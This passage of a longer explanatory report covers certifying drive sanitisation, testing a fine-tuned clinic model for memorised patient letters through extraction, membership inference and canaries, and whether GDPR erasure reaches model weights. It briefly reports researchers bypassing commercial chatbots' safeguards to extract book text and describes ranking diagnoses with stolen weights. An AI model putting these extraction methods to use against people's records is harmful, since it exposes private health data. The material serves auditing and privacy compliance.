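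Deleting a key also does not affect text that someone has already decrypted and copied elsewhere. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that users or software may move data out of the area it was meant to stay in. This happened when the clinic assembled its training file. Software decrypted each letter and wrote it into a single file encrypted under its own key, so destroying the keys to the patient's four original letters would leave four readable copies in the training file.

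### Certificates and missing drives

After sanitising a medium, the organisation completes a paper or electronic certificate for it. The draft allows organisations to skip the certificate for large numbers of media holding data of very low confidentiality. Technicians can scan the bar code on each drive's label as they work. The final guideline calls for more detail when the method is cryptographic erase. According to BitRaser, this includes the encryption settings, how the organisation handled the keys and how the device dealt with errors.

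Each certificate covers one device, so a set of certificates cannot show whether an organisation failed to sanitise others. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore recommend recording each medium when it enters the organisation, when it leaves the place where it was last used and when it reaches the place of sanitisation. The organisation can then identify a drive as missing if it has the first two records but not the third.

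The US markets regulator, the SEC (2022), found that Morgan Stanley's wealth-management arm had failed as far back as 2015 to dispose properly of devices holding customers' personal information. On several occasions it hired a moving and storage company with no experience in data destruction to decommission thousands of hard drives and servers. The SEC's order covers the closure of two data centres in 2016, according to a database of enforcement cases at NYU Law. Lincoln Daily News' *Morgan Stanley to pay $35 million to settle SEC charges* reports that the devices ended up with a third party and then in online auctions, with the personal information intact and unencrypted. The bank recovered only some of them.

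The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in October 2020. In September 2022 the firm agreed to pay the SEC another $35 million, without admitting or denying the findings, over failures that affected about 15 million customers. Morgan Stanley said that it had notified the affected clients and had "not detected any unauthorized access to, or misuse of, personal client information", according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley hit with $35 million SEC fine over data security* (2022). This is weak reassurance, because someone who buys a drive at auction and reads it at home leaves no trace on the seller's systems.

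Reading these drives did not require a laboratory, and the finer distinctions between clearing and purging would not have mattered. Ordinary encryption would have helped a great deal, provided the keys were not kept with the drives. Checking the contractor's certificates against a list of the drives would have helped a great deal too.

### The certificate for the clinic's drive

Suppose nobody at the clinic remembers when the old drive's encryption was turned on, so the clinic relied on a block erase, and the drive reported success. The table fills in the fields from the NIST draft with invented details. The clinic has also added the results of the technique and of the verification, because Hatfield's summary of the records that ISO/IEC 27040 requires includes them.

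| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model and serial number | Acme, S-900, 00417 |
| Organisation's property number | Clinic 12 |
| Media type | Flash memory |
| Media source | Patient-records server |
| Confidentiality before (optional) | High |
| Sanitisation method | Purge |
| Sanitisation technique | Block erase of the whole drive; completed without errors |
| Tool and version | nvme-cli 2.11, issuing the NVMe Sanitize command |
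| Verification method | Completion status and full read; no old data returned |
| Confidentiality after (optional) | Low |
| Destination | Reuse inside the clinic |
| Backups (optional) | Older backups on other media, each with its own certificate |
| Verified by | IT technician: name, date, location, contact details, signature |
| Validated by | Data protection officer: the same details |

Before signing, the data protection officer checks the grounds for rejection. Block erase suits flash memory, the command covered the whole drive, and the technician knew the tool. The officer also needs the manufacturer's statement that the Sanitize command reaches the spare capacity, because the full read could not check that. If the manufacturer won't provide one, the officer can reasonably send the drive for incineration instead of signing.

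The certificate has no field for the target data. A patient who received a copy would learn that the clinic had purged a drive with a certain serial number, but not that the drive had held her letters or where else they had been stored. To answer her request, the clinic needs a list of every place that held the four letters and a certificate for each medium it sanitised. It can keep an audit log, which Hatfield counts as another form of proof, to show that it left her letters out of the new database and the training file of 49,996 letters. The list also includes the checkpoints and the deployed model, but the clinic has nothing to certify about them yet.

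## Testing whether a trained model holds a person's data

The clinic knows that it trained its model on the patient's four letters, but this does not show what the model kept from them. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) argues that finding out what a model has stored requires examining the model, not its training data. A model has limited capacity and training involves chance, so some records leave almost no trace in it. A model can also produce information about a person that was in none of its training records.

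Researchers test for a record in three main ways. They try to extract its text, they look for a statistical sign that the model trained on it (membership inference), or they plant invented records, called canaries, before training and look for those. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that most such tests check whether the trained model gives a passage a higher probability than some reference would.

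### Extraction

In the standard extraction test, the tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50 as a prompt and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. The tester usually makes the model pick the most probable token at every step, so that the same prompt always produces the same output.

Carlini and colleagues first made the risk widely known in 2021. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts that they obtained names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only prompts. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT. These results showed that extraction was possible but did not measure the risk for any particular record.

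A single answer is a poor guide to the risk that a model will reproduce memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the model's most likely token was correct for the first 36 tokens of a passage, but the next correct token was only the second most likely. The standard test always picks the most likely token, so it chose the wrong one and recorded a failure. But chatbots normally pick tokens partly at random, and with that setting the model would produce the whole passage in 16.2% of its answers.

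Hayes and Swanberg's group therefore measure the probability p that one answer contains the passage. The probability that at least one of n answers contains it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the probability that a single answer contains the passage, is 0.001, a person who asks once will almost certainly not see it. The probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 1,000 answers and about 95% after 3,000.

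Testers can calculate p without generating thousands of answers by running the known passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which anyone with the weights has.

Testing a model many times on each passage can reveal much more memorized text than testing it once. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. The version with 2.8 billion parameters reproduced 1.3% of the passages in the standard test, which takes one answer per passage, but 9.04% were extractable with enough attempts. For the version with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

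Requiring an exact match also hides some memorisation. A letter that comes out with a comma missing still reveals the diagnosis. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted matches with up to five changed, added or missing tokens. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages from its training data:

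| What counts as extraction | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| The single most probable answer matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Matching answers have a total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The figures in the bottom row are lower bounds because the search can miss some matching answers. The rates stayed near zero on passages written after the model's training.

### When a match is evidence of memorisation

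A model can produce text that matches its training data without having memorised it, for example by copying words from the prompt or completing a stock phrase. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a training set and then enlarged it. Once the set was large enough, their models reproduced passages from it hardly more often than passages outside it, so the remaining matches came from general skill at predicting text.

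Testers therefore need controls, comparable passages that were not in the training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) found that when the target was only ten tokens long, OLMo 2 correctly completed 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of the controls, so about 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives.

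Comparing a suspect passage with unseen control passages can give a test with a known error rate. The tester scores the suspect passage and the controls the same way, and claims memorisation only if the suspect passage scores higher than every control. With 99 controls, an ordinary unseen passage has at most a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. The tester can allow more false positives by requiring the suspect passage to beat only a lower-ranked control. The error rate holds only if the controls are comparable to the suspect passage. Medical letters, for example, would look memorised next to newspaper articles because they are more formulaic.

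If the passage does not meet the threshold, the test is inconclusive, because the model may still hold the passage in a form that another prompt would bring out. The method limits false positives, but its false negative rate is unknown.

A passage can also exceed the threshold and still be practically impossible to extract. For some books, the threshold for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was as low as 10⁻²⁷, and nobody could generate enough answers to see a passage with a probability near that. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable" only for passages that someone is almost certain to obtain in a realistic number of attempts.

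### Low averages and fully memorised books

Developers often report one extraction rate for a whole training set, which is a poor guide to how much of any single document a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection the books came from, yet it had memorised almost all of *1984*. Passages with at least a 1% chance of extraction covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book but 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

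Those models were open-weight and had no safeguards against reproducing training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025, bypassing safeguards where necessary. They recovered 95.8% of the Harry Potter book almost word for word from one model, but only 4% from another, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. A refusal is weak evidence that the text is absent, because a safeguard can block text that the weights still hold.

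Few patient letters exist in thousands of copies, as famous novels do, but the average test result can still differ greatly from the result for a single patient. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models by Knolle and colleagues, in which a test of whether data had been used in training barely beat chance overall. The test was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

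### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a record was in a model's training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on records they trained on. They also make small errors on easy records, so the strongest tests estimate the error to expect on each record with and without training on it. To do this, the tester trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large collection, so that some have trained on any given record and others have not. The tester then checks which group's errors are closer to the target model's error on that record.

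Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether records had been in a model's training data, using 128 reference models per test and target models of up to about a billion parameters. They measured success by the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data, where guessing gives 0.5. Under typical training conditions, this chance stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 records that the test most confidently flagged as training data, 287 had not been in it.

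The reliability of a positive result also depends on what share of the tested records are members. Suppose a test catches 20% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of 10,000 records are members, it flags 1,000 members and 50 non-members, so about 95% of its positives are correct. If only 1% are members, it flags 20 members and 99 non-members, so about 17% of its positives are correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar drop for well-trained models and recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk.

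Correctly identifying a record as training data does not mean that anyone can extract its text. None of the 713 correctly flagged records was practically extractable, and the easiest would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. Morris and colleagues also reported models on which membership inference scored 0.97 out of 1 but extraction recovered nothing.

The clinic already knows that the four letters were in the training data, so it would use the test to look for a trace too faint for extraction. A negative result would be weak evidence that no trace remains. Shrishak, in *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, notes that a well-developed model may resist membership inference. The test may therefore fail to detect a record even if no one has tried to remove it.

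### Canaries

A canary is an invented record that the developer plants in the training data. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) explains that, because the record was planted, a model that later reproduces it must have memorised it rather than produced it by coincidence. If a developer plants the sentence "The locker code is 4071" and the model later completes it correctly, the model cannot have learned the code from any other document.

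Carlini and colleagues proposed a finer measure in 2019, called exposure. The tester ranks the true code among all the codes that could have stood in its place, by the probability the model gives each. Exposure is

log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code).

With 10,000 possible codes, the top-ranked code has an exposure of about 13.3, and a code ranked near the middle has an exposure of about 1. A randomly chosen code that the model has not memorised is equally likely to have any rank, so treating a top-ten rank as evidence of memorisation gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

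A low rank means only that the model did not memorise this canary in a way the prompt reveals. Graßhoff and colleagues add that results depend heavily on how the tester words the canary and the prompt. Only someone who controls the training can plant canaries. The results measure the model's general tendency to leak, which may not answer one person's request. Testers also usually look for exact wording, and *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict what someone can learn by asking ordinary questions.

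The clinic planted no canaries before fine-tuning. It could repeat the fine-tuning with canaries, but this would test its training recipe, not the model its doctors use. It can still use the ranking idea and rank the patient's real diagnosis among other diagnoses.

### What makes a model memorise more

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. Hayes and Swanberg's group found that phone numbers that occurred more often in the Pythia training data were easier to extract. Repeated passes over the same data have a similar effect. In membership tests by Hayes and colleagues, one model's score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Records that appeared late in training were also easier to detect, probably because less training followed to overwrite their effect.

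The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger Pythia models reproduced more of the Enron emails. Membership tests also worked better on larger models when all the models trained on the same amount of data, but not when the amount of data grew with model size.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the clinic's situation. They fine-tuned models on real case reports, giving each case an invented patient identifier and training the models to name the diagnosis. Then they removed the case description and asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. A model could do better than guessing only if it had memorised which patient had which condition.

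Memorisation was stronger with smaller training sets and with higher learning rates, which make each correction to the weights larger. It also grew when training continued after the model had stopped improving on unseen cases. Stopping at that point prevented much of the memorisation, but not all. Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped there.

Stopping training early protected unusual records least. In another experiment, 20 of 2,000 invented job applicants had a random four-digit number that could not be predicted from the rest of their files. The model memorised these 20 numbers almost perfectly, while its average error looked normal. Improvement on the ordinary applicants kept lowering the average error, so training continued, and the model memorised the 20 numbers more strongly with each pass. A patient with a rare disease whose letter is in a collection of routine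 ones faces a similar risk.

The clinic's model would have had room to memorise letters even if Morris and colleagues' estimate of capacity is too high. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another family of small models, measured with a similar method. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could still hold 0.8 gigabytes, four times the size of the 50,000 letters as plain text, although the published model has already used much of that capacity.

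### Why nobody can point to the record in the weights

If a test finds that a model has memorised a letter, the obvious next step would be to find the weights responsible. Shrishak writes that the best known methods for tracing a record's effect rely on influence functions. These estimate how the weights would change if one record had been missing, without training the model again. The estimate is

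change in weights ≈ H⁻¹g,

where g measures how the record's own error changes with each weight, and H, a table of second derivatives, measures how sharply the total error curves when the weights change.

The line fitted to five points earlier was y = 0.2 + 1.6x, and deleting the point (5, 10) changed it to y = 2.0 + 0.7x. The formula predicts that the intercept will rise by 0.72 and the slope will fall by 0.36, but the real changes were 1.8 and 0.9. The estimate has the right direction but only 40% of the right size, because H still includes the deleted point. For the point (3, 5), which lay exactly on the line, the formula correctly predicts no change. The formula is least accurate for a point far from the rest, which is often the one whose removal matters most.

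For a language model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers can only approximate it. Shrishak adds that training is partly random, so the same data can produce different models. Even a perfect estimate would show only small changes spread across a huge number of weights, with no separate place to erase. Shrishak also cites Thudi and colleagues' finding that two models can end up with similar weights after training on entirely different data. The weights alone therefore cannot prove which records produced them.

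Other researchers look for where a model holds a particular fact. In causal tracing, they garble a prompt so that the model gets the fact wrong, then restore its internal signals one layer at a time until the right answer comes back. In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the layer identified by causal tracing did not predict which layer's weights were best to edit to change the fact, and that edits to other layers often worked.

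Merullo and colleagues (2025) had more success with memorised text as a whole. They split a model's weights into components by how sharply the model's error curves along each one. Removing the low-curvature components suppressed much of the model's word-for-word recitation, including of passages the researchers had not targeted, but also damaged its arithmetic and recall of facts. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found that memorised text that reads like ordinary language becomes entangled with general language ability, which makes it hard to remove after training. They proposed reserving neurons for memorisation before training begins, so their method cannot help with an existing model.

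*Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) presents a method for models that are already fine-tuned. It uses the contrast with a reference built from the same records, minus the personal information, to choose which neurons to remove. This may find neurons that leak personal information in general, but the clinic has to find what belongs to one patient among thousands. Graßhoff and colleagues still describe measuring a single record's influence as an open problem.

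### Facts that came from somewhere else

Some of what a model can produce about a person may not come from that person's records. In the book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They still extracted a few passages from one copyrighted book, but these were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, that very likely appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

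The clinic's letters overlap in the same way. A letter about the patient's husband might mention her illness, and a letter about her sister might list it under family history. Removing the patient's four letters would leave these mentions in place.

The model can also infer the patient's disease. If a doctor enters her name and medication, the model may name the disease that the drug treats, because it learned the connection from other patients' letters. Or it may guess. If a tenth of the clinic's patients have diabetes, a model that always answers "diabetes" will be right about one in ten. The clinic could detect such guessing by asking the same question about invented patients. To find out whether a fact came from the real patient's letters, the clinic would have to compare the model with one trained without them.

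### Testing for the four letters

An extraction test needs the text of the letters, which the clinic has just purged from its drive, so it would have been wiser to test first. Suppose the patient has kept copies and lends them to the clinic, which stores them under a separate encryption key until it finishes its work on the model.

The clinic tests the version of the model that its doctors use, because compressing the weights for deployment may change what the model leaks. For each letter, the clinic picks the passage that gives the diagnosis or treatment. It then prompts the model separately with the text just before that passage, the patient's name and date of birth, and ordinary questions about her. The letter's score is the highest probability the model assigns to the passage or a close variant in response to any of these prompts.

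For controls, the clinic uses 199 letters that it wrote after the fine-tuning, to patients it had never written to before, and scores them in the same way. If a letter beats all 199, the false-positive rate is at most 1 in 200. Across four letters, the chance of any false positive is at most 2%. Suppose the highest control scores one in a billion, and the patient's letters score as follows (the results are invented):

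| Letter | Probability that one answer reveals the passage | Answers needed for a 63% chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Memorised |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | Memorised |
| 3 | 1 in 100 billion | 100 billion | No claim |
| 4 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion | No claim |

A receptionist who happened to find the best prompt for letter 1 and tried it five times would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing the passage. The clinic could reduce the risk further by limiting how many questions each user can ask. Ordinary use is very unlikely ever to reveal the passage from letter 2.

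Neither point protects the patient against someone who has a copy of the weights. That person can write 200 versions of the sentence, each with a different possible diagnosis, and rank them by the probability the model assigns, as in a canary test. If the model has memorised the passage in letter 2, the true diagnosis may well come first, even though the model would almost never write the passage unprompted.

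The clinic can report that this test did not detect letters 3 and 4, but not that the model has forgotten them. It could look for fainter traces with membership inference. This takes less computation for a clinic than for the developer of a large model, because the clinic can make each reference model by fine-tuning the published weights on part of its own letters.

The checkpoints saved during fine-tuning need their own tests. If the model was trained on letter 3 shortly before the clinic saved a checkpoint, that checkpoint may reproduce the letter more readily than the final model does.

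## Deciding whether the duty to erase reaches the model

The clinic's test found that its model had memorised passages from two of the patient's four letters. Whether the clinic must remove them from the weights is a legal matter, and it comes down to four questions:

1. Does the model contain personal data?
2. Can the clinic identify the patient in it?
3. Does one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR apply?
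4. Do cost or technical limits excuse the clinic?

The duty reaches the model if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. Regulators disagree most about whether weights contain personal data and whether cost is an excuse. Their opinions, guidance and public statements address models in general, so an organisation handling a request has to work out the answer for its own model.

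### Whether weights contain personal data

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. Whether someone is identifiable depends on which ways of identifying them the controller, or anyone else, is "reasonably likely" to use. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, here the clinic.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, how this definition applies to AI models. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. This information no longer looks like the original records, but someone may still be able to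 extract it.

Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant. The likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. The controller has to supply the evidence, and regulators should normally expect a thorough evaluation.

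Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Suppose the clinic's model has memorised only letters 1 and 2 of the 50,000. The model would not be anonymous, even though a developer might well report that rate, 0.004%, as negligible.

The phrase "reasonably likely" limits which attacks count, as the level of effort does in the storage standards. The EDPB lists the factors to consider: how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what else an attacker may already know, how much time and money an attack would take, and what technology is available or in development. A controller who claims that a model is anonymous has to consider every reasonably likely attacker, whereas a drive's owner has some freedom to choose which attacker to protect against.

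A regulator may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download. But the evaluation should also cover direct access to the weights and unintended disclosure of the model. A clinic, for example, cannot test only what its receptionist could extract by typing prompts.

In the clinic's test, one answer in 1,000 revealed the passage from letter 1. A script collecting one answer per second would reach a 63% chance of obtaining the passage in less than 17 minutes. If the prompt was the patient's name and date of birth, which every receptionist has, the clinic could hardly call the likelihood insignificant. It would have a better argument that the risk is small if the prompt was the text just before the passage, because almost nobody has that text.

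Obtaining the passage from letter 2 in the same way would take about four months. Someone with a stolen copy of the weights could find the diagnosis much faster by ranking the possible diagnoses, so the answer for letter 2 depends on how likely such a theft is. The test was inconclusive for letters 3 and 4, which does not help the clinic much, because the clinic has to show anonymity. Letter 1 alone establishes that the model contains this patient's data.

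A model needs no test if its purpose is to supply personal data from its training set, for example by imitating a particular person's voice or answering questions about named individuals. In the EDPB's view, such a model cannot be anonymous. The clinic built its model to draft new letters, but if it had also meant doctors to use it to look up a patient's history, the model would have contained personal data by design.

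In July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg took the opposite view, arguing in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. A model splits text into tokens, often breaking up names, and stores only how tokens relate to one another across the whole training set. The authority reasoned that such a fragment, unlike a customer number, does not point to anyone. It also argued that extracting training data can take disproportionate effort. On this view, the patient has rights over what doctors type into the system and what it answers, but not over the weights.

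The argument from tokens is flawed because it would also apply to a compressed file, which contains no readable names even though anyone with the right software can restore them. The EDPB notes that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that software may be able to extract that information. The argument from effort is better because it applies much the same test as the EDPB, but whether it is true depends on the model. It is false of the clinic's model if a receptionist's script can recover the passage from letter 1 in 15 minutes.

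The Hamburg view also carries less weight than it did in July 2024. Under the GDPR, if a national authority does not follow an EDPB opinion, another authority can bring the matter to the Board for a binding decision.

California settled the question by changing a legal definition. Under Assembly Bill 1008, which amended the state's consumer privacy act and has been in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The clause sets no limit on the effort needed to extract the information, so it seems to cover even a system that would reveal a passage once in ten million answers. But it refers to systems, not models, so a business might argue that a filter on the answers makes its system incapable of outputting personal information.

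The bill widened the definition that the existing right to deletion relies on, but did not create a new right to erasure. The existing right covers information a business has collected from the consumer. The act also largely exempts medical information that health privacy laws already protect, so a Californian clinic's letters would probably fall outside it, regardless of what the clinic's model could output.

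In *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, its response to a 2024 consultation, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires organisations to be able to fulfil people's requests concerning the training data and, "if a model contains personal data, the trained model itself". Data in a model can be personal even if the developer cannot tell whom it concerns, because under the definition it is enough that another person could tell. Some trade bodies overlooked this when they told the ICO that such data is not personal.

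In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition in roughly this way. Under the proposal, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person itself, even if someone else could. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), a Swedish law firm's summary of an essay by the law professor Douwe Korff, reports that this change has been withdrawn but that attempts to revive it continue. Korff believes the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. It could have helped a company that downloads a model and knows nothing about the people in its training data, but it would have made little difference to the clinic, which knows who its patient is.

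### Finding the patient in the model

A controller may accept that its model contains personal data but say it cannot tell which of that data is the patient's. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, controllers that do not need to identify people for their own purposes do not have to keep, collect or process extra information just to answer requests. If such a controller can demonstrate that it cannot identify the person, Articles 11 and 12 let it decline to act, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

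The French regulator, the CNIL, has somewhat encouraged controllers to use this argument. In guidance quoted by Graßhoff and colleagues, it wrote that identifying a particular person in a model "does not seem possible today, in the general case". A controller could then show that it cannot identify the person, except in the rare cases where the weights encode the data explicitly.

There are reasons to read Article 11 broadly. Testing a model for one person's data may itself be the kind of extra processing that the article does not require. It can also expose other people, since a prompt about the patient might reveal her husband's diagnosis. But Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading would give controllers a dangerous loophole. Almost any developer, particularly one that has never checked, can truthfully say it does not know what its weights hold about a given person.

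The ICO is less willing to accept the argument. It says controllers should not apply Article 11 so broadly that it undermines people's rights. They have to assess each case, tell the person if they cannot identify her, and offer her an easy way to provide more information.

The disagreement is partly about what "identify" means. A controller may not know whom some data concerns, or it may know this but be unable to say which weights hold the data. Article 11 is most naturally read as covering only the first case. The clinic knows who its patient is. It has borrowed her copies of the letters and found passages from two of them in the model's answers, so it would struggle to demonstrate that it cannot identify her.

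If the patient had not kept copies, the clinic's position would be a little stronger, because it has purged its own copies. She could still give the clinic her date of birth, her diagnosis and the names of her medicines, and it could test the model for those. The developer of a large general-purpose model has a harder problem, because its training data may mention hundreds of people with the same name, and the developer may have no reliable way to tell which of them has written to it.

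### Which ground for erasure applies

The patient also needs one of the grounds in Article 17. The stored letters easily met the ground that the data is no longer necessary, because the clinic no longer had a reason or a duty to keep them. That ground should cover the model too, even if the clinic objects that the model is still in use and was shaped by its training data. The model has kept a passage or two about her illness, and the clinic does not need those to draft letters to other people.

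Other grounds depend on the legal basis for the fine-tuning. If the clinic relied on the patients' consent, she can withdraw hers. If it relied on its own legitimate interests, she can object, and the clinic then has to show compelling grounds that override her interests. The ICO points out that the right to erasure does not apply if there is an overriding legitimate interest in continuing the processing, but it is difficult to see what that interest would be for 4 letters out of 50,000.

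Health data needs more than a legal basis, because it belongs to the special categories of data that Article 9 prohibits organisations from using unless a specific condition applies. In *Mind the gap*, a comparison of the UK and EU guidance published in October 2026, Jameson observes that none of these conditions fits model development neatly or generally.

If the clinic had no valid condition, the fine-tuning was unlawful. That is a separate ground for erasure, and every other patient could use it too. The EDPB leaves the consequences to regulators, who decide case by case and can even order a company to delete a model. It adds that if the controller later makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the earlier breach should not make its later use unlawful.

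Developers who collect text from the web have been offered some relief from Article 9. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, draw on an EU court ruling about search engines. According to Jameson, incidental collection of special category data may escape the strict prohibition if four conditions hold:

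- The processing resembles what a search engine does.
- The developer did not intend to collect such data.
- The developer could not easily have known beforehand that it would collect it.
- The developer takes measures to prevent its spread.

The clinic cannot use this route because the guidelines do not cover an organisation's own data, though they note that the law still applies to such data. The clinic also knew that every letter was about someone's health. The guidelines matter more to whoever trained the open-weight model that the clinic started from.

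Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies on behalf of the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, issued on 4 December 2026, reports that it told several companies they may not train on special category data, such as health data, unless they comply fully with the GDPR. The DPC also told them that training models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR at all, and the companies that had planned to do so agreed not to.

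The part about private communications concerns messages that AI agents access through people's email and messaging accounts, so it does not clearly apply to a clinic's own letters. The part about health data does apply to them in principle, and a regulator that takes this position is unlikely to be lenient with a clinic that cannot name the Article 9 condition it relies on.

The statement reminds people that they can opt out of training, but it does not address data that a model has already absorbed. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September report on five years of supervising AI products, has the same emphasis. It describes voluntary discussions with companies before they launch a product, and it has a chapter on the right to object but none on erasure. Keeping a record out of training is much easier than removing it later, but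 it does not help the clinic's patient, whose letters are already in the model.

### Whether cost is an excuse

The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain the model without it. According to Graßhoff and colleagues, Juliussen and colleagues argue that a person has a legal basis in Article 17 to demand this, because full retraining is the only current method with a theoretically proven guarantee. The CNIL, by contrast, writes in its guidance that a request for erasure "may in principle be rejected" because retraining "comes at a very high cost".

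The wording of the GDPR supports Juliussen and colleagues' view. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made data public must take reasonable steps to inform others who use it, but may consider the available technology and the cost. Under Article 19, a controller must report the erasure to everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The basic duty to erase in Article 17(1) has no such limit. Since the legislators wrote limits on effort into the neighbouring provisions, it is hard to argue that they forgot one here.

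Article 12 allows a controller to refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request, but its example of an excessive request is a repetitive one, and the patient has asked once.

The GDPR's recitals support the CNIL's position, since they say that data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against others, including the freedom to conduct a business. A developer that had to repeat months of training for each erasure request could not operate a model. Methods of removing data that need less computation may make the model worse, and Graßhoff and colleagues consider it unclear how much damage would justify refusing a request. They add that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, so a developer's duty to erase data could conflict with its duty to keep such a system accurate.

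Both arguments skip a step. Juliussen and colleagues assume that erasure requires a method with a proven guarantee. No storage standard requires such a guarantee for a disk, and the EDPB does not require one for a model. Under the EDPB's test, a model would no longer contain the patient's data if nobody could reasonably obtain that data from it, whatever method the controller had used. Retraining is therefore one way to reach the required result, and a controller may use another method if it can show that the method worked. That condition is hard to meet because there is no standard way to verify such a method.

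The CNIL's argument assumes that retraining is expensive. This is true of a large model trained from scratch, but the clinic only has to repeat its own fine-tuning. At about four characters per token, its 50,000 letters contain around 50 million tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion. The cost of training grows roughly in line with the number of tokens, so one pass over the letters takes about

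50 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 1/300,000

of the computing that went into the original model. Testing the new version before doctors use it may well cost the clinic more than the training. If requests arrive often, it can deal with several in one run, since Article 12 gives it a month to respond and up to two more for complex or numerous requests.

In the ICO's consultation, developers and their trade bodies mostly argued that retraining was impractical or not feasible, and that organisations should instead handle erasure with filters that block certain answers. Civil society groups replied that users can get around filters, and that a model is unlawful if its developer cannot uphold people's rights. The ICO warned that filters might not be enough, because they leave the data in the model. It also complained that developers had given it no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures that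 would let people exercise their rights.

The ICO did not accept the lack of a remedy as an excuse. Data protection law requires organisations to build in safeguards from the outset, and if they have no effective tools to comply with requests, their processing may be unlawful, depending on the legal basis. This is the best answer to the argument that erasure costs too much. It would be odd if a company could escape the duty because erasure is ruinously expensive in a system it chose to design that way.

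Two years later, the ICO's tone had softened somewhat. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO set up a programme in 2025 to supervise eleven developers of large general-purpose models. It chose them based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. It had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation.

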